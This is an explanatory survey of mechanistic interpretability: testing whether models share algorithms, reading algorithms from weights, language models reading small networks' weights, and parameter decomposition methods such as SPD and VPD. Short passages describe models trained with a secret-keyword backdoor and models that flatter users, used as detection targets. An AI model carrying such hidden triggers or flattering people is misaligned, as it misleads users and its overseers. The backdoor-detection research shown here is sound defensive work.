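*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. The method alters parts of each model that seem irrelevant to the task, then checks whether altered versions of different models resemble each other as much as altered versions of the same model do. On a task with six known algorithms, pairs of models scored high when they used the same algorithm and low when they didn't. On the indirect-object task, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92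 within the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. But the method depends on correctly identifying the irrelevant components, so a mistaken circuit could distort its results.

If the choice between explanations matters and no test settles it, researchers can report what the remaining explanations agree on and where they differ. A full list of 45,500 readings would be too long to be useful. Mahale's results, for example, could be reported as 48 percent of analyses pointing mainly to early layers, 44 percent to late layers and the rest to middle layers.

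Others argue that an explanation only has to be useful. When critics described the dormant-route problem, defenders of DAS replied that its directions still let researchers predict and control a model's behaviour. In the three-neuron example, the direction contains the input and controls the output, so it would be good enough for steering the network. But it would not help make the network ignore its input, because $h_3$ carries that information. Usefulness is a reasonable standard if the researcher says what the explanation is for and tests it on that use.

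### A checklist for readers

1. **Alternatives.** Did the researchers look for other circuits or algorithms that pass the same test?
2. **Analysis choices.** Does the main claim survive other defensible metrics, ablations and prompts, and what share of the analyses supports it?
3. **Random comparison.** How does the method score on a random network, or with random circuits of the same size?
4. **Interactions.** Did they ablate components together, activate them where they are normally inactive, and try several strengths?
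5. **Patched directions.** Does the effect remain without the part of the direction that can't affect the output, and does the rest vary on ordinary inputs?
6. **New predictions.** Did the explanation predict the result of an experiment that nobody used to build it, preferably one close to its intended use?

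## Reading an algorithm from the weights by hand

A network's weights are the same for every input, so an algorithm read correctly from them also covers untested inputs, whereas an intervention shows only how the network behaves on the inputs tested. Reading the algorithm of the three-neuron network with two routes took a few lines of algebra. Researchers have also read algorithms from the weights of part of an image classifier and some very small transformers, but they have mostly failed to do so for large language models.

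### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues identified the curve neurons in InceptionV1 partly from the photographs that activated them most. These neurons are in an early layer, and each detects curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels at a different orientation.

The researchers then looked at how the network builds these neurons. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each one to a simpler, earlier curve detector, with one weight for each relative position. When both detectors prefer the same orientation, the strong positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve. The later neuron therefore adds up signs of a curve at the points where pieces of that curve should be. (The grid comes from multiplying two sets of weights together, which ignores a ReLU between them.)

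In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the whole construction of a network's curve detectors and used it to build curve detectors from scratch. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, according to a summary in the Alignment Newsletter. Edge filters combine into lines, and lines and early curves combine into the full detectors. The detectors are rotated copies of each other, so understanding one orientation explains the rest and reduces the work about 50-fold.

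For the reconstruction, one researcher set the weights by hand without looking at the originals. The resulting neurons responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations much as the original neurons did. This is better evidence than a plausible description, because a misunderstood step would probably have produced neurons that didn't work. But unlike the original, the copy was not robust to colours and textures, so the explanation leaves out whatever provides that robustness. Olah and colleagues also found many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

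### Where a head looks and what it copies

The first and last matrices of a transformer contain one vector per token, so researchers already know what each vector stands for. Elhage and colleagues used this to read attention heads in small transformers without MLP layers. They multiplied matrices together to express each head as two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

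Before the softmax, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is the query times the key:

$$(W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j.$$

In the first layer, ignoring position, each $x$ is simply a column of the embedding matrix $W_E$. Putting the embedding into this formula gives the query-key table (QK). Following a token through the value, output and unembedding matrices gives the value-output table (OV):

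$$\text{QK} = W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E, \qquad \text{OV} = W_U W_O W_V W_E.$$

The QK table shows where the head attends, and each entry is the score that a current token gives to an earlier one. The OV table shows how that attention affects the output, and each entry is how much the head raises one token's logit when it attends fully to another. For example, Elhage and colleagues found that an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" made "nes" more likely, as in "Knesset".

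The tables also predict mistakes. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", to help complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". What the head copies depends only on the token it attends to, so it promotes both "mind" and "bay" in each case, including in the wrong phrases "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the tables.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a large database, since they can look up any entry but can't keep it all in mind. They looked for ways to summarise the tables, particularly to find copying heads, which make the token they attend to more likely to come next. They tested for copying by checking whether the OV table's eigenvalues were positive, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in one model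 copied.

This summary can mislead. Both eigenvalues of the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

are 1, but the −1 on the diagonal means that attending to the second token makes it less likely. Elhage and colleagues treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, not as proof.

### Deriving an induction head

If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the next token is probably "Potter". A head in a one-layer model can look back to the first "Harry", but that position has no information about the token after it, and the "Potter" position has none about the "Harry" before it.

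Two heads in successive layers can solve this. The first attends from every position to the one before it. Write $P$ for its product $W_O W_V$. After the first layer, the stream at position $j$ contains $x_j + P x_{j-1}$, which is the token itself plus a record of the previous token. For the head in the second layer, write $M$ for $W_Q^T W_K$. Leaving out what the first head adds to the query, the score from $i$ to $j$ is

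$$x_i^T M\,(x_j + P x_{j-1}) = x_i^T M x_j + x_i^T M P\, x_{j-1}.$$

The last term compares the current token with the token before $j$. As a table over pairs of tokens, it is $W_E^T M P W_E$. If the large entries of this table lie on the diagonal, the score is high when the two tokens are the same. The head then attends from the second "Harry" to "Potter", because the token before "Potter" is also "Harry". If the head's OV table also has a large diagonal, the head raises the logit of "Potter".

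Suppose a match scores 5 and nine other positions score 0. The softmax gives the match a weight of $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or 94 percent, so the head copies almost nothing else.

This pair of heads forms the induction mechanism, and the head in the second layer is the induction head. The derivation does not depend on which tokens repeat, so the mechanism should also continue a repeated string of nonsense absent from the training data. A table of common word pairs could not do this. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as the algebra implies.

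### Modular addition

Addition modulo 5 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5, so 3 + 4 = 2. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) uses modular addition as an example of a network solving a simple problem in a way that people wouldn't. A small transformer learned to do modular addition using waves, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

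Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the method in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). To add $a$ and $b$ modulo $p$, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is approximately a weighted sum, over a few values of $k$, of

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, which is true only of the correct answer. For $p = 5$, $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, the scores are:

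| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| $k = 2$ | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With $k = 1$ alone, the network would already answer 2, but with a lead of only 0.69. Adding $k = 2$ increases the lead to 2.5. Using more than one value of $k$ matters much more when $p$ is large. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied added modulo 113, where the lead with $k = 1$ alone would be only 0.0015.

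School trigonometry shows how a network can compute these scores. With $w = 2\pi k/p$:

1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these, using $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$ and the matching formula for the sine.
3. The output weights for each answer $c$ contain $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$. They combine the results using $\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$.

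Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the weights. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the embedding mainly used a handful, and the weights from the MLP neurons to the answers used five. Ablations supported this, since removing one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform worse, while removing everything except the five made it perform slightly better. The weights alone did not explain the whole algorithm, because the explanation of the multiplication step relied more on the neurons' activations.

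Other networks learn something different. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that small changes in settings or starting weights can lead a network trained on the same sums to another algorithm, or to both at once. The alternative averages the two waves before multiplying:

$$\frac{\cos wa + \cos wb}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}.$$

The extra factor depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$, so the scores do too. In the example above, the scores shrink to 0.81 of their size for $k = 1$ and 0.31 for $k = 2$. If the numbers are 2 apart, the two factors swap. A network that uses both frequencies still answers every sum correctly, so you can't tell from its accuracy which algorithm it learned. An explanation of one trained network doesn't necessarily apply to another, even when both learned the same task perfectly.

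### Proving a bound

If a network answers 10,000 random questions correctly, its error rate on similar questions is probably below 0.03 percent, but it could still fail on rare ones. An explanation based on the weights can sometimes guarantee how the network behaves on all inputs.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) read an algorithm by hand from the weights of small transformers. They trained 151 of them to find the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible lists. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each number added to the list requires 64 times as many runs. A shorter proof has to use the network's simple structure, in which the attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it.

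Imaginary figures show how this becomes a proof. Suppose someone checks the QK table and finds that the largest number always scores at least 3 more than any smaller one. If it appears once among four numbers, it gets at least $e^3/(e^3+3)$, or 87 percent, of the attention. Suppose the OV table shows that attending fully to the largest number gives it a lead of at least 5 over any wrong answer, and that attending fully to another number costs it at most 20. The lead is then at least

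$$0.87 \times 5 - 0.13 \times 20 = 1.75,$$

so the network is right on every such list. The proof needs only a search through two tables, not 16.8 million runs.

If the largest penalty in the OV table is 40, the same calculation gives −0.85, so the proof fails. The network may still answer every list correctly, because the lowest attention and the largest penalty may never occur on the same list. Checking which combinations can occur would give a better bound but make the proof longer. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found this trade-off throughout. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

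The main difficulty was the small irregularities that the explanation doesn't cover. A short proof has to assume the worst case for all of them at once, and the resulting losses add up from step to step. The problem should be worse in larger networks, which have more steps.

### Obstacles in large models

The algebra for attention-only models depends on splitting the network into separate paths from input to output. MLP layers don't split this way. Each ReLU neuron can be on or off, and each combination gives a different linear formula. A ReLU layer with 3,072 neurons, the width of an MLP layer in GPT-2 small, would allow up to $2^{3072}$ combinations. GPT-2 uses a smooth curve instead of a ReLU, so its MLP layers don't reduce to a set of linear formulas at all. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out partly because they had made much less progress with them.

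Ameisen and colleagues faced a separate problem, interference, as their main obstacle when they tried to read transcoder weights. A large weight between two learned features does no harm if they are never active together, but whether they are active together depends on the network's inputs, which the weights don't show.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, measured how much this missing information matters. They gave GPT-6 Astra tasks on small networks, such as finding the input that produces the largest output, or repairing a damaged classifier. Astra could write programs to analyse the weights, but could run a network only 50 times. It solved all 448 problems whose answers followed from the weights alone, and 514 of the 742 (69 percent) whose answers depended on real data it couldn't see.

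The researchers made the tasks harder until Astra began to fail, so the 69 percent isn't a general success rate. Almost all the failures involved trained networks, whose weights may be harder to analyse. But some failures came from the mistakes one would expect from ignoring nonlinearities and inputs, such as treating a nonlinear network as linear or assuming that similar weights mean similar behaviour.

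### Bilinear layers

One way around the ReLU is to train a network without it. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used neurons that multiply two weighted sums of the input:

$$(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x).$$

Each output of such a layer is a sum over pairs of inputs, so a table $B$ with one entry per pair describes it completely, as $x^T B x$. No neuron switches on or off. For inputs of 0 and 1, the product $x_1 x_2$ is an AND gate, and one can rewrite it as

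$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1-x_2)^2.$$

The two squares correspond to the eigenvectors of $B$. In an image classifier, each eigenvector is a pattern of pixels that a researcher can look at. Pearce and colleagues found that a few such patterns explained much of how a small network recognised handwritten digits, and used the patterns to design images that the network misclassified.

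The method works best for a single layer. A second bilinear layer multiplies products together, so its outputs depend on groups of four inputs, and the table needed to describe them is far larger. Bilinear layers also don't prevent interference. Other researchers train networks with few non-zero weights, or automatically split the weights of ordinary networks into parts.

### Learned features described from weights

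With a transcoder, researchers can apply the token tables to learned features. The method of Golimblevskaia and colleagues, called WeightLens, describes each feature as follows:

1. Multiply the direction the feature reads by the embedding of every token, and keep tokens with exceptionally high scores. Do the same with the direction it writes and the unembedding, to find the tokens it promotes.
2. Find earlier features with exceptionally strong connections to this one, and add their tokens to the candidates.
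3. Run the model on each candidate token, and keep those that activate the feature.

For GPT-2, "exceptionally high" in the first step means at least four standard deviations above the average. If the scores were random and normally distributed, one or two of the roughly 50,000 tokens would still score that high, so the check in step 3 is necessary.

WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8 percent of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. These descriptions were about as good as those based on activations, and often clearer, although the features were more likely to respond to things the descriptions left out. Many of the remaining features depend on context, so no list of tokens can describe them. Descriptions of these features based on activations also tended to be poor.

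Weights can also help predict what a feature does to the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two learned features that both respond to "green" and promote similar tokens. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other didn't change it. The second feature's connections led mostly to features for the numerical colour codes used on web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature did change the answer.

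The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 from example texts alone, 0.381 with the strongest downstream connections added, and 0.355 when it also saw the tokens that each feature promotes. The gain is small and based on few examples, and it doesn't come from weights alone, because Anthropic gave more importance to connections between features that are often active together.

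### Language models as readers

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's weights, printed as text, and say what the network had learned to do. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Claude, notes that Astra correctly identified which of three image generators drew circles, squares and triangles, but mistook their filled shapes for outlines. Astra couldn't tell from the weights which of two language models flattered its users, though it could when shown their attention patterns.

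In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) confirmed that Astra could name the game a network had learned to play. Astra failed when they shuffled the weights, so it was not just guessing. But much of the answer was visible in the first layer. Each input to that layer represents one kind of object on one square of the board, so a simple heatmap of the weights shows a paddle's row or the corridors of a maze.

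The researchers then trained networks on three games of their own. Astra found the layout every time, including the nine holes of a Whac-A-Mole game, but missed most of the rules. In its description of Whac-A-Mole, the player caught moles by stepping on them, but the game required a separate action. In another game, it did not identify the target as the source of the bullets.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) used image classifiers to test whether Claude Opus 5.5 was reading the weights or relying on memory. Claude was good at local arithmetic. It inferred that one network had stopped training after about three updates, because a running average that starts at 1 and keeps 90 percent of its old value at each update had fallen to about $0.9^3 = 0.729$. But when Ahmed changed the order of the classes in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a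 well-known set of small photographs, Claude still used the familiar order. It correctly separated the four vehicle classes from the six animal classes but called the vehicles animals. It also described a highly accurate satellite image classifier as one for animal photos and labeled its tree output "frog". Ahmed ran most of these tests only once.

Network size limits how well models can read weights without tools. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that Astra read networks with 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) reports that Astra could read and audit medical prediction networks with up to 38,401 weights when it had a calculator. But it did just as well when it could only query the networks, so access to the weights gave no measurable advantage on those tasks.

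Reading the weights might still reveal hidden behaviour that queries would miss. Goworek and colleagues tested this with pairs of small language models, training one model in each pair to produce gibberish after a secret keyword. Astra read the weights without running any code and picked the poisoned model in all ten attempts when the poison had been present throughout training. When the researchers added it afterwards, Astra was right in seven of ten, which could be luck. It never found the keyword or described what the model would do.

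The results were very different for a Breakout-playing network whose weights Astra had set itself, with only 815 of the 20,486 non-zero. Astra had designed this network as a set of rules, so its weights contained rules to find. Two language models turned the weights back into a short program without running the network, and the program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

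### Very small networks that nobody has explained

Trained networks can be hard to explain even when they are far smaller than this. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each. One of them reads ten numbers in turn and must identify the second largest. It has 16 neurons and 432 weights: 16 from the input to the neurons, 256 between the neurons, and 160 from the neurons to the ten possible answers.

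The Center had a full explanation of a version with 10 weights, but not of the one with 432. All 432 weights would fit on one printed page, and someone could use them to calculate the network's answer to any list by hand. The Center wants an explanation good enough to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation.

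## Splitting trained weights into simple parts

A single weight is a poor unit for explaining a network, because one step of a computation can involve thousands of weights, and each of them may also serve many other steps. Parameter decomposition looks for better units automatically. It splits the trained weights into a sum of parts, most of which the network can do without on any given input. Bushnaq and colleagues want the parts to meet four requirements:

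- They add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the unneeded parts, wholly or partly, doesn't change the output.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

Adding up to the original weights is not enough, because every matrix has endless splits that do so. Take a layer that copies two numbers unchanged. One can split its matrix by coordinate, or into a part that handles the numbers' sum and a part that handles their difference:

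$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If only one of the two numbers is non-zero at a time, each input uses one part of the split by coordinate but both parts of the split by sum and difference. If the two numbers are always equal, each input uses only the sum part of the second split but both parts of the first. The weights are the same in either case, so the best split depends on the inputs.

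### From APD to VPD

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in 2025. Each part it produced had a value for every weight in the network, so a hundred parts took a hundred times as much memory as the network. APD used gradients to estimate which parts mattered on an input and kept the top few. Researchers had to guess in advance how many to keep. APD found the right parts of toy networks only within a narrow range of settings.

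*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the parts much smaller. SPD splits each matrix into rank-one pieces $uv^T$. For an input $x$, a piece outputs $u\,(v \cdot x)$, which is the direction $u$ scaled by how much of the direction $v$ is in $x$. In a matrix with 768 rows and columns, a piece takes 1,536 numbers, while the full matrix takes 589,824. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which lets SPD separate computations on learned features in superposition.

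SPD also replaced the gradients with a trained predictor of each piece's importance and checked the predictions by removing random amounts of the unimportant pieces. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of every toy network in the study, including two that were too difficult for APD.

However, random removal rarely finds the worst combination. When researchers trained with random removal alone on larger models, an optimiser could still find combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal made the output worse than random guessing. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire therefore added this optimiser to the training and called the result adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

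### How VPD works

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a leftover, $W = \sum_c u_c v_c^T + \Delta$.
2. Run the original model on some text and feed its activations to a second network. For every piece at every token, this network predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 (removable) and 1 (necessary).
3. Multiply each piece by a mask $m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$, where $r_c$ is between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The leftover always has importance 0.
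4. Run the model with the masked weights and compare its output probabilities with the original's.
5. Adjust the pieces and the importance network to lower a loss with five terms.

| Loss term | What it penalises | Requirement it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output when every $r_c$ is random | Removal in any combination |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when an optimiser chooses the $r_c$ to do the most damage | Removal in any combination |
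| Importance | High values of $g_c$ | Few parts per input |
| Frequency | Pieces that are important on many tokens | Simplicity |
| Leftover | A large $\Delta$ | Adding up to the original weights |

The frequency term is meant to discourage a rank-one piece from doing two unrelated jobs. In some decompositions, a piece seemed to do one job when $v \cdot x$ was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The importance term doesn't discourage this, since one piece that matters on 50 tokens gets the same penalty as two that matter on 25 each. The frequency term adds a penalty of about $n \log_2(1+n)$ for a piece that matters on $n$ tokens. Splitting the single piece into two therefore lowers this penalty from 284 to 235.

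### Why removal in any combination matters

Without this requirement, a decomposition could pass as good while containing no information about how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with a lookup table. The table has one piece for each training input, which produces the right output on its own and is counted as important only on that input. One more piece, never counted as important, makes the pieces sum to the original weights.

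A network with a single weight, $y = 3x$, and two possible inputs, 1 and 2, shows the problem. The lookup table has a piece A = 3 for the input 1, a piece B = 3 for the input 2, and a leftover C = −3, which add up to 3. On the input 1, the output is correctly 3 whether B and C are both removed or both kept. But removing only C leaves a weight of 6 and an output of 6, so the table fails. A single piece of 3 passes because it is important on both inputs and there are no other pieces to remove.

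The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If a few pieces explain the output on one input and a few others explain it on another, all of them together should still give the right output on both. Researchers could then build from explanations of single sentences to an explanation of how the model closes brackets, for example, and eventually to one of the whole model.

The requirement, though, is too strict for a network with superposition if taken literally. Suppose 100 unneeded pieces each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Together they cancel, but removing only the 50 downward shifts raises the output by 0.5. VPD's evaluation therefore makes the optimiser use the same $r_c$ for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find removals that do damage on many inputs.

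### A language model in 9,972 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They allotted 38,912 pieces to its 24 matrices, and 9,972 of these were in use after training. On average, 205 pieces were important at each token, about 2 percent of those in use.

The original model's loss was 2.71. With all the pieces switched on but no leftover, it was 2.72. Random masks raised it to 2.84, and keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94. In terms of loss, these last two increases are equivalent to losing most of the training, since the original model had already reached 2.84 after 27 percent of its training and 2.94 after 12 percent.

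In four VPD runs, with capacity ranging from half to four times the original, the number of pieces active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (The count of 9,972 uses a looser cutoff.) This stability is good evidence that VPD avoids the feature splitting seen in transcoders. In one comparison, 57 percent of a small transcoder's features had more than one close match in a larger transcoder, compared with 2.7 percent of pieces in the corresponding VPD runs.

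Whether VPD is more accurate than transcoders depends on how the transcoders are trained and tested. When the researchers replaced all four MLP layers, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under all three ways of counting parts. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train to imitate each layer separately. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, some did better than VPD when tested under the same conditions they were trained in. With 16 active features per layer and every transcoder reading the original model's activations, the loss rose by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

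The transcoders lost this advantage when each one's input included the errors of the ones before it. The loss then rose by 2.9 to 3.5, while VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42. An explanation that works only under its training conditions is a poor guide to what the original layers compute, so VPD's stability may matter more than the transcoders' lower error.

VPD does worse on repeatability. Two runs with different random seeds produced pieces whose closest matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 for the directions they read and 0.48 for the directions they write. Ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81, and untrained pieces scored 0.13. The four requirements therefore don't seem to single out one decomposition in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

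### One attention behaviour in several heads

Studies of attention usually treat each head as a unit. In the second layer of this model, one head puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, and other heads put a smaller share there. Researchers would normally call only the first one the previous token head.

VPD's pieces can span all the heads in a layer. Each head's attention score is a sum of contributions from pairs of one query piece and one key piece. One pair is almost always active. Its query piece is important on 96.7 percent of tokens and its key piece on 99.8 percent. In several heads, this pair contributes most to the score when the two tokens are close together. When the researchers removed this query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no noticeable effect.

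The same query piece also pairs with a key piece that responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to the most recent of these boundaries, at distances that differ between heads. A head can therefore take part in several behaviours that it shares with other heads, and a circuit made of whole heads can't separate those behaviours.

### "The princess lost her crown"

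After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how, the researchers kept the pieces fixed and searched for the smallest set that would preserve this one prediction even when an optimiser again removed the others in damaging combinations. This left 150 pieces.

Two routes contribute most to the prediction "her". One carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer, using a general mechanism that attends to the previous token. Removing the attention piece that writes this information changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other starts from the verb "lost" and uses the MLP layers to make pronouns such as "her" more likely.

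When the researchers repeated the search without the optimiser, only six pieces remained, and they formed almost exactly these two routes. This six-piece circuit did very well on the usual test, which removes everything else. It gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's, and it also worked for "The lady lost". But when the optimiser chose which other pieces to remove, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the 150-piece circuit.

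The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but the model also has routes to other words, and the small circuit leaves out whatever suppresses them. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in much of the earlier work on circuits, which tests a circuit by removing everything else at once.

A matching prompt about a prince gave a circuit of 160 pieces, 95 of which were also in the princess circuit. The six-piece version of the prince circuit predicted "his" even when the researchers ran it on the princess prompt. They take this to suggest that "his" may be the default, which the model changes only when the text indicates a woman.

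### Stronger attacks on the decomposition

The third requirement holds only against a fairly weak optimiser. The table shows how far the model's output probabilities moved from the original's, measured by KL divergence, as the optimiser took more steps to find a damaging combination:

| Optimiser steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

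Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the model is confidently wrong. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore badly damages the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because of the interference in superposition, but they think a much better result is possible. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough, but suggest that a decomposition should at least withstand the removals people are likely to make when they study or edit the model.

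Redundancy is a separate problem. Suppose a decomposition of the three-neuron network has one piece for each of its two routes. When $x = 1$, removing any amount of one route leaves the output at 1, so only the other route's piece counts as important. The decomposition passes every removal test but misses half of the mechanism. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) note in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that nobody has yet solved this problem for parameter decomposition.

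### Editing the weights by hand

If a piece is a working part of the network, changing it should change the network's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons such as ":)". They changed the output direction of a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, so that it strongly promoted the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

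They compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. Fine-tuning on 947 examples did better than the hand edit, with fewer side effects both on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and on other text. Fine-tuning on only 10 examples still did better on the nearby tokens, but worse on other text. The researchers had picked an easy case, since the model had several pieces devoted to emoticons. VPD could still be useful where nobody has labelled data, because they used the piece itself to find the fine-tuning examples.

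Vigouroux and Sharkey report more convincing edits. Their version of VPD decomposes only what the model needs for chosen inputs and leaves everything else undivided. They applied it to a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside the embeddings. The inputs were two common lines of Python, "import numpy as" (completed with "np") and "import pandas as" (completed with "pd"), and the method found 248 pieces. Removing the pieces specific to one prompt erased its completion and barely changed the model's behaviour on other text.

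They then swapped the directions written by the "np" and "pd" pieces in two matrices, after scaling them to match. The model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and most of its other predictions hardly changed, including "np" and "pd" in unrelated contexts. This is better evidence than an ablation because the training never rewards pieces for working after a swap. The two pairs of pieces were also the only ones they tried. But short memorised phrases are easy to edit, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect facts about the world to be harder.

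Restricting the inputs also saves computation. Extracting the pieces that the four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, took about 7 percent of the computation needed for the full decomposition. A model with only these 1,638 pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS but failed on every other language tested.

### Dependence on data

VPD's pieces are made of weights, but its importance network uses activations recorded on text to determine which pieces matter, so VPD does not rely on weights alone. Based on the sizes that Bushnaq and colleagues list, this network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. If the text never triggers a behaviour, such as a response to a secret keyword, no piece is important for it, and nothing in the training encourages VPD to separate that behaviour from the rest.

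The method may also be hard to transfer to other models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, ran VPD on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B. They asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five texts, four that activated a piece and one that didn't. It was right 20 percent of the time for VPD's pieces, no better than guessing, and 62 percent of the time for pieces from their own method, ASPD. However, VPD's developers say at least three of its settings usually need extensive tuning for each new model, so a poorly tuned run could explain some of the gap.

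ASPD relies on activations even more explicitly, because it trains a single list of learned features both to rebuild the model's activations and to switch pieces of the weights on and off. Cao and colleagues also ran both methods on a matrix from Qwen-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, and ASPD again did clearly better. But ASPD doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original weights or to be removable in any combination, since adding these requirements had mixed or negative effects in their tests. It therefore has no direct safeguard against something like the lookup table. A high score on the odd-one-out test can't replace that safeguard, because it shows only that a piece is active on similar texts and doesn't establish that the network uses the piece as a separate part.

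### Sparse weight decomposition

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) proposed a way to split a matrix that takes much less compute. It approximates the matrix as the product of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero, $W \approx AB$. Column $i$ of $A$ and row $i$ of $B$ form a rank-one piece, as in VPD, but with few connections. A VPD piece in the output matrix of a GPT-2 small MLP layer can read from all 3,072 neurons and write to all 768 entries of the residual stream, whereas a sparse piece uses only some of them.

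The method has no importance network, and it needed less than 1 percent as much data as transcoders or VPD to imitate a matrix equally well. In tests on GPT-2 and on Qwen models with up to 27 billion weights, it also produced circuits with fewer connections. However, the test on the largest model replaced only one matrix.

The comparison of circuits has two weaknesses. First, the original VPD never approximated the matrix well enough to be included, so Yan and colleagues used a modified version that trains on the matrix's own output. Second, counting connections favours a method designed to have few of them. The count is still meaningful, since fewer connections are easier to inspect, but VPD is designed for a different kind of simplicity. It uses few pieces on each input, while the sparse pieces all stay switched on unless a researcher removes them.

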